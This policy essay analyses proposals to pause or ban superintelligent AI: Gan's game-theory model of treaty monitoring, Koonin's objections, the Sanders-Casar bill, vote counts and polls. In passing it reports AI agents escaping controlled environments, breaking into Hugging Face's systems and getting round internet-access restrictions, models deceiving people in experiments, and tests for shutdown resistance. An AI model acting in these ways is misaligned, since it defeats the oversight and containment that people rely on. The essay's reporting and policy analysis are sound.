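Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, built a mathematical model in *Agreements Have a Clock* of how long the United States and China would have reason to comply if they agreed to pause. In the model, one country leads and the other is six months behind. Both stop improving their AI but continue safety research, and their computing power keeps doubling every six months.

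If the follower secretly resumed work on the first day of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. It would need only 8.6 months if it started after one year and 5.7 months if it started after two, because it would have more chips by then. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to detect cheating and respond, even though its visible advantage stays the same.

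Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, 1.0 in an open race and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. Cheating is therefore tempting even when the other side complies. If *q* is the chance that inspectors catch a cheat in time, and a cheat who is caught ends up in the open race, complying is at least as good when:

2.5 ≥ 1.0*q* + 3.2(1 − *q*)

This holds when *q* is at least 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%. As the time to respond gets shorter, the countries need more intensive monitoring to keep *q* that high. Neither will accept monitoring that reduces its payoff by more than 1.5, the difference between its payoffs from a mutual pause and a race.

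| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, after which the two countries have no reason to renew their cooperation. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last at least until month 31.8 of a 36-month pause. By then the pause would end before a cheat could catch up, so Gan's game no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, cooperation is not worthwhile even on the first day.

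Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. The date also depends on other assumptions. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme after catching a cheat, the date is month 10.9 instead. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, cooperation never starts at the original monitoring cost. Even when cooperation is possible, an open race remains a stable outcome, because a country that expects the other to cheat will cheat too.

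The model's standard of deterrence is also low for something that might kill everyone, since a cheat whom inspectors catch 32% of the time still succeeds 68% of the time. By Gan's formula, reducing a cheat's chance of success to 10% would cost each country about 5.2 at the start, more than three times what it gains from the pause.

In a variant with much higher risks, where an open race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart doesn't deter cheating. Cooperation works only from month 6.1, when safety research has made a race more survivable, until month 10.4. The more a government fears superintelligence, the less believable its threat to respond by building it. This may be the best argument for the sanctions and force in the MIRI draft, despite their difficulties.

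Catch-up times shrink in this model only because the stock of chips keeps growing. If computing power stopped growing, the follower would still need 12 months to catch up after a two-year pause. The MIRI draft would let the council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, and Gan's results suggest that the treaty should require such a limit.

### Koonin's objections

*Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) gives three reasons why a worldwide limit on AI development would fail. Koonin is a physicist at Stanford's Hoover Institution and was an under secretary in the US Department of Energy. He doesn't discuss the MIRI draft, but his objections apply to it, and the draft's commentary answers many of them.

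His main objection is that inspectors would have nothing to inspect. Uranium enrichment needs big plants and rare materials, but a data centre that trains an AI model looks much like one that forecasts the weather. Developers can copy the finished model in seconds, and the methods are public. For a determined person, he writes, "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice".

This is true of small models but a poor description of the largest training runs, which need thousands of specialised chips from a few factories and a great deal of electricity. Two data centres may look alike from the road, but inspectors inside can measure network traffic and rerun a declared computing job. Cloud companies also know who rents their chips, and American rules already make them responsible for checking some of those customers. Koonin's objection is strongest when applied to the draft's research limits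 and to models that have already spread. It will also get stronger as efficiency improves. He and Barnett therefore disagree less than they seem to, since Barnett also thinks the chance to verify a ban is disappearing, while Koonin thinks it has already gone.

Koonin also argues that governments keep agreements only while doing so requires little sacrifice. He points to the Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris climate agreements, which fell far short of their aims. AI brings military power as well as money, so governments would be more tempted to cheat. He says democracies would obey in public view, while authoritarian governments could treat the rules as optional.

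Scher and colleagues would answer that a country gains nothing by cheating if the result kills its own people too. This would deter a government only if it believed in the danger, and Scher and colleagues accept that neither Washington nor Beijing believed in it enough in mid-2025. Gan offers a better reply from history, the Montreal Protocol, under which nearly every country helped phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But manufacturers could find substitutes for those chemicals, while an army that expects AI to win wars has no obvious substitute for it. Koonin's fear that only one side would comply is the easiest to answer in principle, because the draft puts foreign inspectors in both countries' data centres. That answer fails for secret sites, because challenge inspections can be vetoed.

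Koonin's remaining objection is that people would miss better AI. Doctors, farmers and programmers all benefit from it, whereas few voters miss a nuclear weapon that their government never built. He thinks no government could resist these groups for long. He also notes that most public anger at AI is about how companies and police use it, so a ban on development has less support than it might appear to.

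The draft would leave existing models running and allow new ones for narrow purposes, which would let much of the work on medical diagnosis and weather forecasting continue. Programmers would lose more, since they rely on general-purpose models that would stop improving. Its authors admit that the plan gives up valuable abilities, costs industry money and surrenders America's lead. How large that loss seems depends on what people expect from the next models. A ban lasting decades would also have to survive many elections in which a candidate could promise to end it.

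Koonin would rather have governments require openness from AI companies, strengthen defences, keep the United States ahead in AI and fund research into how models work. Scher and colleagues reply that defence may come too late, because attackers could use a new AI ability before anyone fixed the weaknesses it exposed. Koonin does support international agreements on a few narrow dangers, including AI that designs biological weapons. By his own account of verification, though, a ban on such AI would be one of the hardest to check, because a small group could run a copied model on a few chips in a private room.

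## The US bill to ban superintelligence and its chances

No government has adopted the MIRI treaty, but two members of the US Congress have proposed a domestic ban on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that day called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill was introduced on 23 September as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House.

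### What the bill would do

The bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause work on "advanced" AI, which means any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The pause would begin immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules.

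After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would submit a plan before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Between those two steps, officials would monitor the model for dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, and supervise the removal of any they found. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, according to the sponsors' press release, reposted as Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Officials might be too late to destroy a system that could overthrow the government.

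People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as forced dissolution. Prosecutors might hesitate to ask for it. Dissolving Google, for example, would close a search engine and an email service that billions of people use, and would hurt its shareholders, including many pension funds. Managers probably have more reason to fear prison than the dissolution of their company.

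The moratorium's length would depend on how quickly the department could hire staff and write rules, which the bill's sponsors would largely be unable to control. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a much smaller agency than a cabinet department, opened in July 2011, a year after Congress created it, and Senate Republicans kept it without a confirmed director for even longer. Under the Sanders bill, senators who used the same tactic and refused to confirm a secretary could prolong a moratorium they opposed. A president who opposed the law could instead fill the posts quickly with people who would write permissive rules.

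### What the threshold catches

The EU's AI Act already uses the figure of 10²⁵ FLOP. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than that poses "systemic risk", and it requires the developer to do extra testing and reporting, but not to pause. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute, had identified more than 30 models above the threshold by June 2025. The number has surely grown since, and almost every leading American model is above the threshold.

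A bill that senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 set the line ten times higher, at 10²⁶, according to Congress Docket, an unofficial guide to legislation. That bill, S. 2938, would have made companies submit advanced models to a federal testing programme. Here is how the two thresholds apply to four well-known models, using Epoch's estimates for GPT-4 and Grok 4 and the developers' own figures for the others:

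| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | 3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 4 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

The table shows a weakness of any compute threshold. A pause that covered GPT-4 would not cover V3, even though V3 was more capable. A pause also couldn't recall the Llama weights that Meta has published.

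The threshold would affect many more companies than the few richest. At the efficiency of V3, which took about 2.8 million chip-hours:

chip-hours to reach 10²⁵ FLOP = 2.8 million × (10²⁵ ÷ 3 × 10²⁴) ≈ 9.3 million

At $2 a chip-hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumed in its accounts, this comes to about $19 million, excluding staff and failed experiments. A cluster of 2,048 chips like DeepSeek's would take about six months, and one of 100,000 about four days. A well-funded start-up could therefore break the law, but a hobbyist or an ordinary university department could not afford to. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he looked forward to "medical breakthroughs". Most specialised medical models use far less compute than this.

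Retraining is a harder case. Companies often improve a finished model with relatively little further training. If officials counted only the new compute, a company could keep making its best model more capable in steps that each stayed below 10²⁵. If they counted all the compute since training began, even a minor repair to an existing model might be illegal during the pause. The MIRI draft deals with this by setting a separate, lower limit for retraining.

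### Defining superintelligence in law

The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system with abilities that "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to have them. That wording might well have covered models already on sale. By 23 September, the system had to exceed human abilities across most domains. Both versions include a second test, which a system meets if it can disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government. In the later version, a system also meets this test if it can destroy humanity.

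The first test depends on which people a court compares the model with and which domains it counts. Today's models beat the average adult at mathematics and programming, but an expert may still do better. Suppose a model outperforms skilled people in eight of ten university subjects but in only five of 20 occupations. If the court counts only the subjects, the model exceeds humans in most domains and is illegal. If it also counts the occupations, the model exceeds them in 13 of 30 domains and is legal.

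Nobody can run the second test directly. Evaluators can check whether a model helps with a virus or breaks into a computer, and then argue about how far those results show that it could overthrow a government. They would be predicting an event that has never happened, and only the overthrow itself would be conclusive evidence, which would come too late to be useful.

This creates a legal problem because the bill carries prison terms. American courts strike down criminal laws that are too vague for ordinary people to tell what they forbid. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court rejected part of a sentencing law because it made judges imagine a typical version of a crime and then guess how much risk of injury it posed. A defence lawyer would argue that the Sanders bill requires a more speculative guess about what an untested system could do to humanity. Prosecutors would also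 have to prove beyond reasonable doubt what the system could do.

The law could also punish attempts, since the penalties cover anybody who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bans. An attempt usually requires intent, which would be easy to prove for companies that use the word "superintelligence" in their names, as Meta has for its AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and as its rival Safe Superintelligence does. They could easily change those names, however. A company that said and believed it was only building a better programming assistant might also reach superintelligence without intending to.

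A ban on development also gives companies an incentive to avoid finding out or reporting what a trained model can do. Suppose engineers test a new model and unexpectedly find that it may meet the definition. Reporting it would mean admitting that they developed something illegal, but if they stop testing, they can say they didn't know. Congress could fix this by protecting companies that promptly report such a model and stop using it. This protection would also give officials their best chance of learning about the model.

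The bill's vague definition of superintelligence would matter little during the pause, because a prosecutor would need only chip records and electricity bills to show that a company had trained a model with 10²⁵ FLOP. Once the pause ends, the compute threshold only determines who needs a charter, and the department must judge whether each proposed model would count as superintelligence. The definition then matters again, unless officials turn it into numerical limits of their own.

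The bill also lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying the system's own functions. Evaluators can test for these earlier than for superintelligence. Casar described the provision as a ban on systems that show them, according to Roll Call. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign. Models have already deceived people in experiments, so an immediate ban on any system capable of deception could cover most of the industry, whereas a warning sign would only prompt a closer look.

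The Hawley and Blumenthal bill's definition of superintelligence also requires that a system can operate by itself for long periods, which would exclude a highly capable program that only answers questions. In the text copied by Congress.wiki, the bill defines "deploy" as providing access outside the developer's custody, so a company could use a model on its own research without deploying it. The Sanders and Casar bill closes that gap by forbidding development too. This matters because Casar's main worry is AI that builds more capable AI without people, and a company would probably do that internally first.

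The US government now calls all AI "super intelligence", which adds to the confusion. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that President Trump told the UN in September that "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, and that he ordered officials to change their documents. The new term doesn't affect the bill legally, since a statute can define its own terms. But voters who hear that Democrats want to ban "super intelligence" may now reasonably think this means the chatbots they already use.

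### Alex Sobel's bill in Britain

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, put forward a British bill on superintelligence the same month. Bills from individual MPs seldom become law unless the government supports them, because the government controls most of the House of Commons' time. The government's AI plans that September included no bill on frontier models.

If a British government wanted a ban, it could pass one far more easily than an American president could. It normally has a majority in the Commons, the House of Lords can delay a bill but rarely stop it, and nobody has a veto in practice. But a British ban would achieve less. It would apply to Google DeepMind's researchers in London, but Google could move the work to California. Sobel's bill is therefore more useful for persuading other governments than for preventing superintelligence.

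### Counting the votes

The American bill lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sanders plans to reintroduce it that month, in a Congress that will be friendlier to him because Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms (Miller, 2026, *Balance of power latest*). According to Common Dreams, the sponsors wanted the bill to be a top priority for a Democratic Congress.

President Trump promised on election night to veto any legislation the Democrats passed, according to Axadle's *Democrats win the US House, taking full control of Congress*. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. The Indian Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026) gives the seats that American news organisations had called by 4 November, when two Senate races and 68 House races were still open:

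| Step | Votes needed if everyone votes | Democratic seats called | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 228 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 228 | 62 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 54 | 13 |

Democrats would have had to win 62 of the 68 open House races to reach the 290 votes needed to override a veto on their own, and even then they would need at least a dozen Republican senators. They could abolish the Senate's 60-vote rule for ending debate with a simple majority, but the two-thirds requirement for an override is in the Constitution.

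The table also assumes that every Democrat would vote for the bill, which is very unlikely. The bill had no cosponsors in September, according to the trade site Forkast, which called it more of a "legislative marker" than a threat to companies. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, wanted "a more measured approach", though it praised the sponsors.

Less drastic bills have struggled too. In June two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft AI law that would override some state laws. Axios' *AI+ Government* predicted a difficult path for it and noted that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies. In September ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up pending AI bills after several AI agents had escaped from controlled environments, according to ExecutiveGov's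 *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. If Congress can't pass a testing requirement after a year of such incidents, it seems unlikely to pass a ban.

Even if the bill doesn't pass, it could make compulsory testing look moderate next to a permanent ban with 20-year prison terms, and legislators who want to seem responsible may settle on testing. Potential presidential candidates for 2028 have already begun to publish AI plans. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report, mentions one that Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, published the day before the bill appeared.

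### Popular in polls

Polls suggest that Americans would welcome restrictions. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would be satisfied by proof of safety, so it doesn't measure support for the first half of the Sanders bill.

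In April and May 2025, Gallup asked about 3,100 adults to choose between keeping government rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and speeding up development with fewer rules. Eighty percent preferred to keep the rules. Because respondents had to choose, this is better evidence that people would accept a slower pace, but rules on data security are much less restrictive than a moratorium.

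Public opinion was already similar in September 2023, when a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, another group that favours regulation, found that 63% of American voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. Congress passed no such law in the next three years.

A bill can fail even when a large majority of the public supports it. In 2013, polls put support for background checks on gun buyers at around 90%, but a bill to extend them failed in the Senate with 54 of the 60 votes it needed. Many opponents chose their senator on that issue, but most supporters did not. AI seems to be in a similar position, since The Indian Express attributes the 2026 election result mainly to the cost of living, the war with Iran and the direction of the country. People who tell pollsters that superintelligence should be illegal may never mention it to a member of Congress, while AI companies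 can pay lobbyists to raise the issue every week.

A survey question also leaves out the counterarguments. During a real campaign, voters would hear that a ban might eliminate jobs, lower the value of their pensions or let China take the lead in AI, and some would change their minds. Others might become more supportive after another serious accident.

Forecasts would be more useful than polls here because forecasters must predict what Congress will do rather than say what it should do. There seems to be no published forecast or betting market on this bill or on a treaty against superintelligence. Well-known forecasting sites mostly cover when advanced AI will arrive, which is little help in judging whether anyone will ban it.

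### Data centres on the ballot

Voters have had more direct influence over the data centres where companies train AI. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, after the city backed a big data centre, residents petitioned for a ballot measure requiring voter approval of large tax-subsidised developments. In 2025 the city council in Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a plan to bring a proposed data centre within the city limits after residents protested against its water and electricity use.

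People in such disputes mostly object to higher electricity bills, water use, noise, tax breaks and the loss of farmland. A developer can meet many of these objections by generating its own power, recycling its water or moving to the next county, but none of these changes makes superintelligence less likely. Some of the objectors may also fear superintelligence, but a vote against a local project is poor evidence of that fear.

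Sanders has tried to connect the two causes. In March 2026 he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate, which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. The bill was still in committee as of June, according to Congress Docket's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

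A moratorium on building data centres would be unusually easy to enforce, because nobody can build a large one unnoticed. It would also slow the growth in computing power, but companies could continue to train models in the data centres they already have, where a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP can take less than a week. A moratorium alone would therefore be a weak ban on superintelligence, though it might attract voters who would never support such a ban for its own sake.

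### Restraint without a law

AI companies showed in 2026 that they could stop some of their own work at short notice. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. In September it again paused training of its most capable models when an agent got round restrictions on its internet access. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks over the summer.

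Sanders's office complained on 3 September that AI companies had promised to halt or pause if their systems became too dangerous but had taken no "meaningful steps" to do so, according to MeriTalk. This was a little unfair to OpenAI, which had already paused some training. But the companies chose what to pause and when to resume, and they paused to repair their security, not to keep their models below a certain level of ability, as a moratorium would.

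The pauses indicate that a company can stop a large training run within days and survive the delay, so a legal order to stop would not require anything technically new. They are much weaker evidence about a pause of several years, during which a company would lose staff and investors, and perhaps its lead over foreign rivals.

Anthropic's policy shows how competition weakens a promise to pause. Until February 2026, the company had pledged to stop developing more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards. It then rewrote the policy, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is understandable, since rivals would continue if Anthropic paused alone, but it is also the best argument for a law that binds them all.

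Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a version of that argument on 12 September in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of their progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed. These statements are not support for a permanent ban, and executives who expect regulation have a reason to help design it. But opponents of any slowdown will find it harder to say that only people who don't understand the technology want one.

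Some of the companies' employees go further. The Los Angeles Times quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who supports the Sanders bill because superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thinks existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. A few endorsements can't show what most of their colleagues think, but they do suggest that some skilled people would willingly leave the field if a ban passed.

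On 29 September, six days after Sanders introduced his bill, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump at the White House. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it. An auditor allowed to see a company's training records could later be useful to a regulator. More immediately, the accord may help legislators who prefer to do nothing, since they can now say the companies are policing themselves.

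### The administration's case and the talks with China

Trump's main argument against a ban is that the United States is in a race. According to Roll Call, he said in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the country was ahead of China "by a lot". He also told the UN that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution", and he rejects what he calls a globalist scheme to control AI. The approach of the G20, a group of large economies, also favored existing regulators that September, according to Forkast.

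The race argument is strong against a ban that only one country adopts. If China carried on, Americans would lose out by stopping and might still face the same dangerous technology, built by a government they trust less. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. His bill only partly addresses their objection, by directing officials to seek such agreements and to use export controls in the meantime.

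But a country that leads "by a lot" could also slow down without immediately falling behind. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the total performance of the world's known AI supercomputers, so an American pause would at first stop most of the largest training runs. How long the pause would be safe depends on how quickly Chinese companies could catch up. The argument for racing also depends on the winner being able to control a superintelligence. Supporters of the ban doubt this, and if they are right, it matters little which country builds one first.

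An agreement with China would weaken the administration's argument, and the two governments have started talking about AI. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, American officials announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. China calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Sanders had urged Trump to discuss limits with Xi, including a ban on superintelligence. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, wanted agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards".

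The governments announced much less than either man asked for. Telling a rival about an accident requires no inspectors and limits nobody's research. It could still prevent a misunderstanding in a crisis, and officials who have met regularly will find it easier to negotiate limits if their leaders ever want them. A treaty setting those limits would need a way to check compliance, which the two governments have not agreed on.

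### An estimate

The chance of this bill becoming law before Trump leaves office in January 2029 is probably below 1%. Suppose, generously, that there is a one-in-ten chance that both chambers pass it, and a one-in-ten chance that Trump then signs it or Congress overrides him:

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%

Both numbers are guesses and are probably too high. The Senate majority of 54 would need six more votes or a rule change to pass a bill that many of its own members have not endorsed, and Trump has built part of his economic policy on encouraging AI.

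Over the same period, the US government is far more likely to restrict a frontier model in some way than to ban superintelligence, because the same administration did so with its letter to Anthropic in June. After another accident, officials could do something similar and call it a security measure instead of a ban.

After January 2029, the estimate depends mainly on who is president. If the president supported a ban, Congress would not need to override a veto, and the main obstacle would be the 60-vote rule in a Senate that might well be less Democratic by then. The bill's compute threshold would also need updating. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP that covers every leading model in 2026 could miss some dangerous ones three years later, because developers keep finding ways to build capable models with less compute.
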